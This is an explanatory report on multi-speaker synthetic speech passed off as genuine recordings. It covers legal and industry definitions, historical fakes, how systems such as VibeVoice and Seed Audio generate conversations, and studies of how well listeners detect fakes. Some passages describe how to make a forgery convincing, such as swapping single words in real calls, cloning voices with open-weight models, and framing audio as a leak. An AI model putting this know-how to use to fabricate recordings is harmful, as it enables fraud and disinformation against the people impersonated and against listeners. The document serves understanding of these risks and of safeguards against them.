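# Synthetic speech conversations presented as authentic recordings: misuse and safeguards

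## What counts as a synthetic conversation presented as real?

A synthetic conversation is audio of two or more people talking in which a machine generated some or all of the speech. Many are harmless, such as dialogues for language learners, conversations between game characters, and podcast-style summaries of documents. A synthetic conversation becomes a fabricated recording when someone presents it as something people really said. For example, a file posted as a demonstration on its maker's website becomes a fabricated recording if someone shares it in a group chat as real.

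### Basic terms

A text-to-speech model turns text into spoken audio. Many earlier models could handle only one or two speakers, but Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four. Voice cloning generates speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of it. With both techniques, anyone who has a script and a sample of each speaker's voice can produce audio of a conversation that never happened.

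Technical safeguards in common use include detectors, watermarks and provenance metadata. A detector is software that estimates from the sound alone whether speech is synthetic. A watermark is an inaudible signal that the developer's system puts into generated audio so that software can later recognise it. Watermarks are distinctive because they carry information in the content itself, according to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency. Provenance metadata is signed information, stored in a separate field attached to a file, that records how someone made and edited the file. Recorders and cameras can also write this metadata, so it can help show that a recording is genuine as well as mark a synthetic one.

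An audible disclaimer is a spoken statement inside the audio that AI generated it. It is the only one of the four safeguards that a listener can detect by ear alone. The model card for Microsoft's *VibeVoice*, a document that accompanies the model's files, gives the example "This segment was generated by AI". The card also rules out using the model for audio presented as genuine recordings.

### Identity, exchange and capture

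Someone who presents a conversation as a real recording claims that the voices belong to the people named, that the speakers said these words to each other in this order, and that a device recorded the sound rather than software generating it. Listeners tend to accept all three claims together, but any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

A recording can misidentify its speakers even when the conversation really took place. If two impressionists record a phone call in which they imitate two politicians, the speech, the exchange and the recording are all real, and only the names are wrong. The same is true of a genuine call between strangers on a bad line, posted under famous names.

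One well-documented fake conversation dates from long before generative AI. In 1983, someone anonymously sent Dutch newspapers a tape of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan apparently quarrelling during the 1982 Falklands War. Reagan urges Thatcher "to control yourself", and Thatcher responds that "We have to use violence". *Declassified UK documents show punk band's fake Thatcher-Reagan recording* (Lawless, 2014) reports that British authorities quickly identified the tape as a forgery compiled from clips of earlier interviews. The anarchist punk band Crass later said it had made the tape to sway opinion against Thatcher before the 1983 election. Although the tape used real recordings of both leaders, they never had this conversation.

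Voice cloning has made it easy to fake capture, meaning the recording of a conversation as it happens. Suppose two ministers talk in private, an official takes an exact note, and somebody later has two cloned voices read the note aloud. The ministers did say those words to each other, but no device recorded them. The audio is no better as evidence than the official's note, though most people will find it much more convincing.

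The news industry's standards body, IPTC (2024), classifies media by how they were made. It has separate codes for media captured from real life by a recording device, composites of several such captures (which would include the Crass tape), composites with at least one generative AI element, and media created outright with generative AI. IPTC deliberately left out a term for "deepfake" because it wanted the codes to describe how a file was created, not anyone's intent.

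The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, describes a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events closely enough for someone to wrongly take it as "authentic or truthful". The test is objective, and the person using the AI need not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission treats content as authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source and making, and as truthful if it is factually correct, so the cloned reading of the official's note is truthful but not authentic.

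IPTC's code for generative AI doesn't distinguish an honest podcast from a forged phone call, and the European definition misses the Crass tape, which involved no AI. When judging a fabricated recording, it helps to know both how someone made the sound and what the audience was led to believe about it. NIST warns that people can also mislead by taking legitimate content out of context, but genuine recordings misused in this way fall outside this subject.

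### Full and partial fabrication

Most research on fake speech has dealt with clips of one person. Ahmed, Janeja and Purushotham (2026), in *Multi-Speaker Conversational Audio Deepfake*, propose a taxonomy for conversations, with three dimensions:

- Context is the social setting, such as a casual conversation, an interview, a debate or a conference.
- Speaker composition is the number of people talking, either two or at least three.
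- Manipulation scope is the extent of the tampering. In the narrowest case only one speaker's voice contains synthetic or altered segments and everyone else's is authentic. In the middle case several speakers have parts of their speech altered, but some of the conversation is still genuine. In the widest case every voice and all of the content is synthetic.

A conversation with some genuine speech left in it is a partial fabrication, and one with none is a full fabrication.

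The dimensions affect how hard a fake is to make and to disprove. A public debate has an audience and probably other recordings to compare with, which a late-night phone call lacks. Each extra speaker is one more voice to clone and one more person who can object. Scope changes what a fact-checker should look for. If the whole call is invented, proof that one party was on a plane at the time may be enough to disprove it. If someone altered a real call, the phone records, the date and both parties' memories will all confirm that it took place, but that doesn't show whether the words in the recording are authentic.

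Ahmed and colleagues think real-world threats are more likely to involve partial fabrication, although they give no count of cases and their dataset contains only full fabrications. They have a decent argument, because attackers can make a fake more plausible by changing key phrases, such as names, amounts or statements of authorisation, and keeping most of the original speech, as *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech* (2026) points out. But a partial fabrication needs a genuine recording to start from. Someone who wants to fake a private call between two heads of government will rarely have one, whereas public speeches supply plenty of voice samples for a full fabrication. It may be more likely that insiders and fraudsters with access to real calls alter them, while outsiders fabricate whole conversations.

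Scope also doesn't show whether a synthetic conversation is deceptive. A clearly labelled AI podcast with two hosts and a forged call between two ministers fall into the same categories for scope and number of speakers, so telling them apart requires checking what the publisher claimed.

### Five test cases

In a labelled AI podcast, two synthetic voices chat about the week's news, and a spoken notice at the start tells listeners that AI generated the programme. Nobody is deceived about identity, exchange or capture, because the publisher claims none of them. The hosts may still get the news wrong, as human presenters can. Because the notice plays only at the start, anyone who posts a ninety-second clip from the middle is sharing an unlabelled synthetic conversation, even though the original publisher has done nothing dishonest. Labelled audio can also still be a deep fake under European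 law, which then requires the label. The European Commission gives the example of audio that clones a newspaper podcast's regular presenters in discussion with a guest.

*An unlabelled AI podcast with invented hosts* is the hardest of the five cases. The voices copy no one, so no one is impersonated or able to issue a denial. Yet the podcast format implies that two people sat down and talked, and these people don't exist. The listener is wrong about exchange and capture, and also about identity, since the names belong to nobody. This matters most when the hosts appeal to personal experience, such as "I tried this for a month", because the claim is worthless if nobody had the experience.

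Radio has always used scripts and actors, and the Commission's guidelines allow for that. AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook, for example, are not deep fakes when there is no deception about who is narrating. But a host is presented to the audience as a real person, and under the guidelines a simulated person who could plausibly exist meets the resemblance requirement. Some evidence suggests that audiences would mind. Edison Research asked weekly podcast consumers how they would feel if their favourite host started using an AI-generated version to present the show. According to TALKERS's *Edison* (2026), 66% reacted negatively and a third said they would feel "deceived". The question was hypothetical and concerned a host listeners already knew, so the results are only weak evidence about hosts who were never real.

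A documentary might use cloned voices to re-enact a meeting from its minutes. If the narrator announces this, the scene is no more deceptive than one with actors. If the film-makers play the audio unannounced over a picture of a turning tape reel, they falsely present it as a recording of the meeting, even if the words match the minutes. If they also filled gaps in the minutes with plausible dialogue, they mislead viewers about what was said as well. The Commission lists inauthentic or untruthful representations in documentaries among the uses likely to mislead. Where a work is both creative and informative, the Commission gives precedence to its informative character, so the ordinary labelling duty applies.

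*A real call with one answer replaced.* A supplier and a manager did speak on Tuesday, and the recording is genuine except for three seconds in which the manager's "not yet" has been replaced with "go ahead". Identity holds, and exchange and capture hold everywhere except in that crucial answer. This case has the least synthetic audio of the five, but it may be the most dangerous to the manager, who has to admit to the call, the voice and nearly every sentence before disputing two words. Replacing only the question can also mislead listeners, by making an authentic "yes" sound like consent to something the speaker never heard.

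In a wholly invented "leaked" call between two politicians, the conversation never took place and no device recorded it. Calling it a leak also helps the forger, because it explains in advance why the source is anonymous, the sound is poor and the file has no provenance metadata. Ahmed and colleagues' motivating example is a recording of roughly this kind, in which a Slovak opposition leader and a journalist seemed to discuss vote-rigging two days before the 2023 election. Both denounced it as fake.

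An alleged leak can also circulate without audio. On 2 December 2026, Russian state media and pro-war bloggers publicised a "transcript" of a call that Emmanuel Macron and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had supposedly held on 16 October, as Teraz.sk's *Londýn* (2026) reported. Britain and France called it fake, according to Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026). Readers of a transcript have to take on trust who was speaking and that the exchange took place. Synthetic audio would have added apparent proof that the call had been recorded.

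### Why a second speaker might add credibility

A single cloned voice can do damage, as in a fake voicemail from a relative or a chief executive. A fabricated conversation may be even more credible, but the reasons to expect this come from how people treat testimony in general, not from findings about synthetic audio.

In a fabricated conversation, the second speaker seems to corroborate the first. When one voice mentions "the money we talked about" and the other replies with the sum and the date, the reply sounds like confirmation from a second witness, as it would be in a genuine conversation. The agreement provides no evidence because one person wrote both parts, but listeners don't discount it until they suspect a forgery.

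A private exchange also seems unguarded, because people who think they are alone have no audience to persuade. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes an experiment by Walster and Festinger (1962) in which participants thought they were overhearing two graduate students in another room but actually heard a recording. Those who believed the students did not know they had listeners were more likely to shift towards the students' opinions than those who believed the students knew. The result fits the "leaked call" well, but the experiment compared two ways of hearing the same conversation, not a conversation with a monologue. A lone voice can also seem overheard, for instance on a microphone that someone forgot to switch off. Dialogue, however, gives the speakers an obvious reason to be talking, which a politician confessing aloud to an empty room lacks.

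A fabricated conversation is also harder to deny than a cloned voicemail, which its target can disown alone. The conversation has two targets, and if one is slow to respond, vague or unreachable, the public may take this as a partial admission. If the two are supposedly discussing a conspiracy, both have the same motive to deny it, so the second denial counts for less than an independent witness's would.

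A second speaker can also make a fake easier to expose. Both people have diaries and phone records, and a firm alibi for either would disprove a wholly invented call. Governments can also respond together quickly, as the British and French governments did over the supposed transcript. A forger must make both voices sound as they do in conversation, which differs from how they sound in a speech. The Crass tape used genuine voices, but Thatcher's press secretary, Bernard Ingham, who knew the speakers' habits, still thought the Reagan section "far too fluent and articulate for the man in ordinary animated conversation", as Lawless recounts.

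## How does a model generate a conversation between several speakers?

Newer models generate the whole conversation as one stream of sound, predicting one small piece at a time from everything that came before it, much as a chatbot writes text. This lets each speaker's timing, volume and tone adjust to what the other has just said, as they do when people talk. Software that produces each voice separately can't do this, however good the voice clones are.

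### Joining separate lines

In the older method, a text-to-speech model reads each line of a script in the right voice, and a program joins the clips with short silences. The silences don't depend on what the words mean, so if the program puts half a second before every reply, an outraged "No!" comes as late as a thoughtful one. The model also has no access to the previous line when it reads a reply, so a person accused of theft may answer in a neutral tone. *FireRedTTS-2* (Xie, Shen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of coherence to this missing context. Joining separate clips also prevents speakers from talking over each other or sounding as if they are in the same room (Finkelson, Segal and colleagues, 2026, *Reference-Driven Multi-Speaker Audio Scene Generation from In-the-Wild Priors*).

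A recent benchmark, *DRAMA-Eval*, suggests how much fluency a conversation can lose when each line is generated separately. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 systems the scripts of real scenes and had an AI judge compare each result with the original recording. A score of 50 means the judge favoured neither. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, which generated every line separately, scored 60.6 for the expressiveness of its Chinese lines, so the judge tended to prefer them to the real performances. Once joined into scenes, the same lines scored only 28.2 for overall fluency.

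Qwen3-TTS, which worked from written descriptions of the characters, also had trouble keeping each character's voice constant across an English scene. It scored 0.40 for consistency, on a scale where 1 means an identical voice. MOSS-TTSD, a dialogue model that had reference clips to copy, scored 0.77.

A voice sample keeps the basic sound of a voice steady, but lines generated separately and then joined still make a less coherent conversation. Microsoft had 20 people rate podcasts made by joining clips from CosyVoice2, a model that handles less than 30 seconds at a time. They also rated podcasts that MoonCast and the smaller version of VibeVoice had generated whole. On a five-point scale, the joined clips scored 3.09 for coherence, MoonCast 3.67 and VibeVoice 3.89. MoonCast scored no higher than the joined clips for realism, which suggests that generating a whole dialogue at once helps coherence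 even when the speech sounds no more natural.

The joined clips scored higher than VibeVoice's output when software measured their similarity to the sample voices (0.68 against 0.55), but the human listeners found VibeVoice's output closer. Microsoft says this is because the software mainly compares timbre, the basic colour of a voice, and gives little weight to intonation and rhythm.

### From script to sound in VibeVoice

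VibeVoice, which Microsoft presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, takes a script with a speaker tag before each turn and a short recording of each speaker's voice. It then works as follows:

1. An acoustic tokenizer converts each voice recording into a series of frames. A frame is a list of 64 numbers that describes roughly an eighth of a second of sound.
2. A language model takes in the frames, labelled by speaker, followed by the whole script.
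3. From the script and any audio generated so far, the language model computes a numerical summary of what should come next.
4. The diffusion head, a much smaller network, turns this summary into one new acoustic frame.
5. A decoder turns the frame into audible sound.
6. A semantic tokenizer extracts the linguistic content of that sound. The acoustic and semantic descriptions go back into the language model, and work on the next frame begins.

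The loop continues until the language model predicts that the speech should end.

The language model is a version of Qwen2.5, an open text model from Alibaba, which Microsoft trained further on podcasts. A pause is a run of near-silent frames, which the model predicts in the same way as any other frames. It learned from real conversations when pauses tend to occur, so nobody has to specify how long a speaker should wait before replying.

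To prepare the podcasts, Microsoft's software transcribed them and grouped the segments by voice to work out who was speaking. It discarded recordings with more than four speakers, and four is also the most that VibeVoice supports. The team left background noise in because noise reduction tends to damage interjections and emotional inflection. VibeVoice can therefore add breaths and lip smacks that are not in the script.

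Microsoft trained the acoustic tokenizer to compress and reconstruct speech, so it preserves how a voice sounds, and trained the semantic tokenizer on speech recognition, so it preserves the words. In an experimental version with only the acoustic tokenizer, the word error rate (the share of words that speech-recognition software transcribes differently from the script) rose from 1.06% with one speaker to 13.74% with three. Adding the semantic tokenizer cut the three-speaker figure to 2.50%. Microsoft also tried using one tokenizer for both purposes, but similarity to the target voices fell to 0.45, compared with 0.64 for the two-tokenizer design.

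The diffusion head solves a problem that text models don't have. A text model chooses its next word from a fixed vocabulary, but there is no such list of possible sounds. The diffusion head instead starts with random numbers and removes the noise in ten steps until a usable frame remains. At each step it makes two estimates of the noise, one that takes the conversation into account (A) and one that largely ignores it (B). It then exaggerates the difference:

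final estimate = B + 1.3 × (A − B)

This pushes the sound further towards what the script and the voice samples call for.

Small errors could still build up, because every frame depends on earlier ones. Microsoft therefore adds random noise to the acoustic frames during training, so the decoder learns to produce good speech from slightly inaccurate frames. Microsoft credits this tolerance with keeping long conversations stable.

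### Why the frame rate matters

Digital audio contains far too many numbers for a language model to process directly. VibeVoice works with 24,000 samples per second, and its tokenizer turns every 3,200 of them into one frame:

24,000 ÷ 3,200 = 7.5 frames per second

A 90-minute conversation lasts 5,400 seconds, so it needs:

5,400 × 7.5 = 40,500 frames

Microsoft trained the smaller VibeVoice model on sequences of up to 65,536 positions (a 64K context). Generating 90 minutes of speech leaves about 25,000 of these for the voice samples and the script. At 150 words a minute, a 90-minute script has 13,500 words, which usually come to fewer than 20,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), so the script and the voice samples both fit.

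At 75 frames per second, a rate that some earlier tokenizers use, the same conversation would need 405,000 frames, more than six times the length of the context. The computation would also grow faster than the number of frames, because a standard language model compares each position with all the earlier ones. Ten times as many frames would require about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Ninety minutes of audio can fit by this arithmetic, but it may not sound good. Microsoft evaluated the models on podcasts of 1 to 30 minutes. The larger model had a word error rate of 1.24% on those lasting 12 to 30 minutes, so half an hour is well supported. Microsoft lacked the computing resources to train that model on sequences longer than 32,768 positions, which hold about 73 minutes of audio even with no script, so the 90-minute figure fits the smaller model better.

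Generation is fairly cheap. On one workstation graphics card, the smaller model takes about 50 seconds to produce a minute of speech.

### Later systems

FireRedTTS-2, from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, generates a conversation one turn at a time. It reads the text of a turn, generates the audio, and then moves to the next turn, using both the words and the sound of the earlier turns. It doesn't need the complete script at the start, so it can also serve as the voice of a chatbot. It supports only three minutes of dialogue, although Xie and colleagues expect that training on longer recordings would extend this.

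In *SoulX-Podcast*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the same alternating arrangement but report conversations of more than 90 minutes. During training, they progressively remove older audio from the model's context but keep its text. The model then relies more on what people said earlier than on how it sounded. Users can also put tags for laughter, sighs and other sounds in the script. In a test with 20 sentences per tag, recognition software found laughter in all 20, a sigh in 17, throat-clearing in 16, breathing in 15 and a cough in 14. These were single-speaker sentences, so the test doesn't show whether a laugh comes at the right moment in a conversation.

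*MOSS-TTSD* (2026) describes a model that can generate conversations of up to 60 minutes with up to five speakers. At 12.5 frames per second, an hour of audio takes 45,000 frames, which fits in a 64K context, but 90 minutes would take 67,500 and exceed it. Accurately labelled recordings of three to five people are scarce, so the developers made extra training examples by interleaving clips of different people. This returns to the older method of joining clips, but only to supplement real conversations.

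The strongest system in DRAMA-Eval was Seed Audio 1.0, a commercial system. According to ByteDance's *From Speech to Audio Creation* (2026), it generates speech, sound effects and background sound together, up to two minutes at a time, and can then extend the result. Users can describe a voice in words, supply an authorised sample, or both. They can also set when each line begins, to the nearest tenth of a second. Pika, a platform that hosts the system, allows up to three reference clips of less than 30 seconds each, according to its listing, *Seed Audio 1.0*.

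Another commercial model, Eleven v3, has tags for laughter, interruptions and overlapping voices, according to ElevenLabs' *Eleven v3 Audio Tags*. Its interface accepted only 5,000 characters per request when the MOSS-TTSD team tested it, so the team generated longer dialogues in chunks of ten turns and joined them.

| System | Length in one pass | Speakers | Source of cloned voices | Laughter and breaths |
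|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice | 90 minutes (tested to 30) | 4 | Short sample | Learned from podcasts |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 3 minutes | 4 | Sample, or extra training on a voice | Emotion inferred from context |
| SoulX-Podcast | Over 90 minutes | Several | Sample, including across Chinese dialects | Script tags |
| MOSS-TTSD | 60 minutes (tested to 12) | 5 | Short sample | No separate control reported |
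| Seed Audio 1.0 | 2 minutes, extendable | Several | Sample, description or both | Described in the prompt |

### What the listening tests found

For its main listening test, Microsoft recruited 24 people and used eight two-speaker dialogues written by a language model. The recordings averaged 7.3 minutes, and each person heard all eight from six systems, about six hours of audio. They rated realism from 1 to 5:

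| System | Realism |
|---|---|
| VibeVoice, larger model | 3.71 |
| VibeVoice, smaller model | 3.59 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro preview | 3.55 |
| ElevenLabs v3 alpha | 3.34 |
| Higgs Audio V2 | 2.95 |
| Sesame CSM | 2.89 |

On this scale, 3 means acceptable with occasional unnatural moments, and 4 means close to human speech with minor shortcomings. The 0.16-point lead over Google could easily be chance, because each system received 192 ratings, which typically varied by about a point. The test included no real podcasts, so it doesn't measure how close any of the systems came to a genuine recording.

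Xie and colleagues compared FireRedTTS-2 with real recordings after training it further on about 50 hours of speech by two podcast hosts. Raters judged which version of a Mandarin dialogue sounded more natural. They chose the synthetic version in 28% of trials and the real one in 44%, and rated the two equal in the remaining 28%. This is an impressive result, but the dialogues averaged only a minute, and few people have 50 hours of somebody else's conversation to train on.

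MOSS-TTSD reports that annotators who compared matching clips from different systems preferred its model to leading open and commercial rivals. The clips lasted no more than 90 seconds, to keep the annotators focused. That length is reasonable for judging naturalness, but it can't show whether a voice remains convincing for an hour. The SoulX-Podcast evaluation used only automatic measures. For Seed Audio, ByteDance reports naturalness ratings above 4 out of 5 in most languages.

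These are all developers' tests of their own products, so DRAMA-Eval is a useful check. It has 1,038 Chinese and English scenes from podcasts, films, interviews and other sources, with an average of seven turns in 43 seconds. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared each synthetic scene with the real one without being told which was which. It did so twice, with the order reversed, and a system won only if the judge chose it both times. The English results for the main dialogue systems were:

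| System | Natural interaction | Fluency across turns | Immersion in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed Audio 1.0 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| StepAudio 3 Gen | 43.4 | 33.8 | 33.6 |
| MOSS-TTSD | 31.4 | 25.3 | 18.9 |
| SoulX-Podcast | 27.7 | 16.2 | 12.8 |
| VibeVoice | 27.1 | 15.4 | 13.3 |
| FireRedTTS-2 | 25.8 | 10.6 | 8.7 |

Seed Audio scored higher than the real recordings on all three measures, and its Chinese scores were even higher, between 67 and 76. The open podcast models scored far lower. The university lab that led the benchmark also helped to build one of those open models, SoulX-Podcast, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking.

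The comparison was uneven, however, because Seed Audio received descriptions of the scene and characters and directions for each line, while the podcast models received only the words, speaker tags and voice samples. When Hu and colleagues withheld the overall scene context from Seed Audio, its English fluency score fell from 54.5 to 48.5. Context therefore helps, but this six-point drop is much smaller than Seed Audio's lead over the podcast models.

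The AI judge is also imperfect. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was 82% on natural interaction, counting half credit when only one side called a tie, and as low as 66% on other measures. It was choosing the better performance rather than spotting the fake, so a dramatic scene could beat the original even if it sounded nothing like a private phone call.

### Overlap, background sound and length

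People often talk over each other, but most podcast models take a script in which each turn follows the last, which has no natural way to mark two people speaking at once. One solution is to give each speaker a separate text channel and generate a single mixed recording from all the channels. Finkelson and colleagues' system, SCENA, instead takes an ordinary description of the scene. A user can write that "the speaker from reference 1" takes a breath and says a line while waves break in the background, and SCENA generates the voices and the waves together.

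SCENA initially had trouble giving each line to the right voice. The model is trained to recover a real conversation from a version with added noise, using the description and clean samples of the speakers' voices. At moderate noise levels, enough of the original voices remained for the model to match them to the samples, so it learned to ignore the description. This failed in use because generation starts from pure noise, with no voices to match. Finkelson and colleagues fixed the problem by training mostly at high noise levels, where only the description shows who should speak.

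On a two-speaker test, SCENA put 86.6% of words in the right voice, compared with 85.5% for MOSS-TTSD and 82.1% for the larger VibeVoice model. Some of the remaining errors may come from the measuring software. When listeners compared SCENA with each of four other systems, they preferred SCENA 60% to 85% of the time, excluding ties. But it can generate only 20 seconds at a time, with up to three reference voices.

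Models can now generate overlapping speech, but it's hard to say how reliably. Finkelson and colleagues demonstrate it with examples but give no success rate, and DRAMA-Eval has no separate score for it.

Developers have likewise moved from removing background sound to generating it with the speech. The developers of SoulX-Podcast removed it from their training recordings, and the MOSS-TTSD team removed it from noisy sources such as films and sports commentary. This makes the speech clear but removes the sense of a real place. *SwanTale* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that background sound added afterwards may not match the voices in timing, loudness or echo. The ByteDance model it describes generates speech and background sound together, as Seed Audio does. DRAMA-Eval doesn't assess background sound, so its results can't show how convincing these combined scenes are.

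The hardest part now seems to be combining long multi-speaker voice cloning with expressive speech and realistic surroundings, which Zhang and colleagues still described as an open problem in August 2026. Systems that can generate an hour or more of conversation produce mostly clean, orderly turns, while those that generate a whole acoustic scene produce only seconds or a couple of minutes at a time.

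### From podcasts to fabricated recordings

A podcast producer and someone faking a private call both want speakers who sound spontaneous, respond to each other and keep the same voices throughout. The model performs the same computation in both cases. It receives voice samples and a script, and nothing in either shows whether the speakers consented or whether the conversation took place. *SoulX-Podcast*, by Xie, Lin and colleagues, lists impersonation and misinformation among the risks of the work.

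A two-minute limit on generated conversation restricts podcasters but may not hinder a forger, who needs only enough audio for one damaging exchange in a supposed leak. Longer generation creates a different risk, because listeners may assume that nobody would fake an hour of small talk around a single incriminating sentence.

Editing tools are especially relevant to partial fabrication. *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weights model, released in October, that can replace a word or sentence in existing speech while keeping the surrounding audio. The company's previous model had to regenerate the whole take to fix one word, which changed everything around it. A producer could use the new feature to correct a name the narrator mispronounced, but someone could also use it to change "not yet" to "go ahead" in a recording of a genuine call.

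Companies can restrict which voices their own services copy, but not which voices other people's models copy. For a fair comparison with commercial systems, *MOSS-TTSD* used its own model to clone voices from those companies' private libraries. In English, software scored the clones of ElevenLabs voices at 0.73 for similarity to the reference clips, compared with 0.67 for ElevenLabs' own output. The model's weights are open, so the company that owns a voice can't stop someone from copying it by refusing a request.

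A model can't learn how a person talks in conversation from samples that don't include any. If the only samples of a politician come from speeches, a model trained on podcasts may make that person chat like a podcast host.

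## Can listeners tell a synthetic conversation from a real one?

Listeners can't reliably tell a synthetic conversation from a real one. In the larger experiments, people who knew that a clip might be synthetic caught between 61% and 73% of the fakes, and mistook about a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. Nearly all this evidence comes from clips of one person speaking for a few seconds. In the one experiment here that used whole synthetic dialogues, listeners caught most of them, but the systems it tested generated each line separately.

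### One voice at a time

*Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) tested 529 people on clips of 2 to 11 seconds, in which one female voice read sentences in English and another read them in Mandarin. About half the participants heard 20 clips one at a time and decided whether each was real. They identified 73% of the fakes and 68% of the genuine clips correctly, with no significant difference between the languages. The model used to make the fakes was already dated.

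Commercial voice cloning made the task harder. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service. Their 300 listeners recognized 60.8% of the clones as synthetic and 67.4% of the real clips as real. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners judged cloned voices to be human almost as often as real ones. They cloned the voices of 40 people, using about four minutes of speech from each. Fifty listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths,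 clicks and hesitations from every recording, including the human ones. This allowed a fair comparison of the voices themselves, but it probably made the real people harder to recognise as human than in an ordinary recording.

Lavan and colleagues also tested 40 synthetic voices that were not cloned from real people. Listeners judged these human only 41% of the time, so invented podcast hosts may have been easier to spot than clones, at least with the tools of 2024. Convincing fakes also seem to make people doubt real speech. Both tests used the same human recordings, but listeners judged 81% of them human when the fakes were invented voices and only 62% when the fakes were clones.

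The largest experiment is an online game that Müller and Choong (2026) describe in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. In it, 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements on clips from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar game in 2021, but they accepted 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real audio. They may be right, but the new game also contained better fakes, which could have made players more suspicious during the game without changing how they listen in daily life.

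| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes caught | Genuine clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, single clips | About 260 | 73% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones in the mixed test | 50 | 30% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

The 71% in the last row is an average over old and new systems. The average for commercial systems alone was 61.3%, very close to Barrington and colleagues' figure.

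These error rates mean that one listener's suspicion is weak evidence. Players in the 2026 game called 71% of fake clips fake, but also 36% of genuine ones, so a verdict of "fake" only roughly doubles the odds that a clip is synthetic. If one clip in 20 is synthetic, a clip that one listener calls fake has less than a 10% chance of being synthetic.

Most of these experiments used English. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* summarises a test in which 54 native speakers of Spanish and Japanese were only 59% accurate. They did better in their own language, whereas Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native English speakers.

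### The same person, or a real voice?

Barrington and colleagues also played 304 other listeners pairs of clips with different words and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When both clips were genuine recordings of one person, the median listener said yes every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the median listener said yes 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11%.

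Clones passed as the right person about 80% of the time, but other listeners took clones from the same collection for real voices only 39% of the time. This is probably because people listen for different things when they judge who is speaking and whether a voice is real. To identify a speaker, they rely on lasting features such as pitch, timbre and accent, and they excuse small oddities because everyone sounds a little different when tired, excited or using another microphone. When they judge whether a voice is real, they treat those oddities as clues. Listeners can therefore identify the right person in a clone with the right timbre but a wooden delivery, and still judge the voice to be fake.

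A fabricated leak mostly has to pass the easier test, because the caption names the speakers and the audience checks only whether the voices sound about right.

### A few false words in a genuine recording

*Partial Fake Speech Attacks in the Real World Using Deepfake Audio* (Alali and Theodorakopoulos, 2025) tested clips of real speech in which a word or two had been replaced and the joins smoothed by hand. The 148 participants could label each clip real, fake or partly fake. They labelled only about 17% of the partly fake clips correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A listener who heard something wrong and answered "fake" was also marked incorrect, so the result doesn't mean that listeners believed the clips 83% of the time.

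Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, used a more informative method. They gave 47 people 20 clips, each longer than ten seconds and with some background noise, and asked them to mark any part that sounded artificial. The researchers then divided the clips into windows of 0.2 seconds and checked which ones people had marked:

| Speech | Share of windows marked |
|---|---|
| Genuine clips | 3.6% |
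| Fully synthetic clips | 8.3% |
| Partly synthetic clips, genuine parts | 11.4% |
| Partly synthetic clips, synthetic parts | 29.3% |

The score for fully synthetic clips is misleadingly low, because a listener who marked one strange word had good reason to be suspicious but would get credit for only a small part of the clip. Even so, listeners were better at locating the fake parts when genuine speech surrounded them. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that the genuine speech gave listeners something to compare the fake parts with.

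A partial fabrication may therefore be easier to notice than a full one if the edit is audible. But listeners missed about 70% of the synthetic windows, and in a business call the only false words might be "go ahead". Both experiments used splicing, and neither tested newer tools that regenerate a word to fit the audio around it, which might make the edit harder to hear.

### Two voices in conversation

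Listening tests have hardly covered dialogue. They almost always use short sentences played in isolation, partly because longer material tires people out, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026).

The experiment that comes closest to testing fabricated conversations is in *Human or Machine?* (2026), by Li, Gao and colleagues. They mainly tested whether voice chatbots could pass as people, but they also made 144 dialogues in which both voices were clones. They either lightly rewrote the scripts of real conversations or had GPT-4o write new ones. Text-to-speech models generated each line separately, and the researchers joined the lines with pauses of about a fifth of a second and added background sound. In an online game, 397 people heard dialogues, mostly 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

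| Source of the dialogue | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Spark-TTS clones | 26% | 37% |
| Nari Dia clones | 38% | Not tested |

Most listeners were not fooled, and longer dialogues were not significantly easier or harder to judge. But these conversations were made with an older method, and models that generate the whole exchange together might be much more convincing. The closest evidence on these models is the developers' comparison of FireRedTTS-2 with real podcast dialogue, but the raters chose which version sounded more natural and might have answered differently if asked which was fake.

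The selection of real dialogues probably affected the result too. Li and colleagues discarded many in which people interrupted each other, because chatbots couldn't yet do the same. Most podcast models also struggle with interruptions, so synthetic conversations might be easier to spot in a test that kept those dialogues.

Listeners' accuracy on single voices doesn't translate directly to conversations between two. Suppose a listener judges each voice separately, as accurately as Barrington and colleagues' participants did, and rejects the conversation if either voice sounds fake. This listener would miss both clones about 15% of the time (0.392 × 0.392), and so catch about 85% of fabricated conversations. But they would accept both genuine voices only about 45% of the time (0.674 × 0.674), and so reject more than half of real conversations. In practice the two judgements aren't independent,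 because the same model usually generates both voices and a convincing first speaker may make the second more believable.

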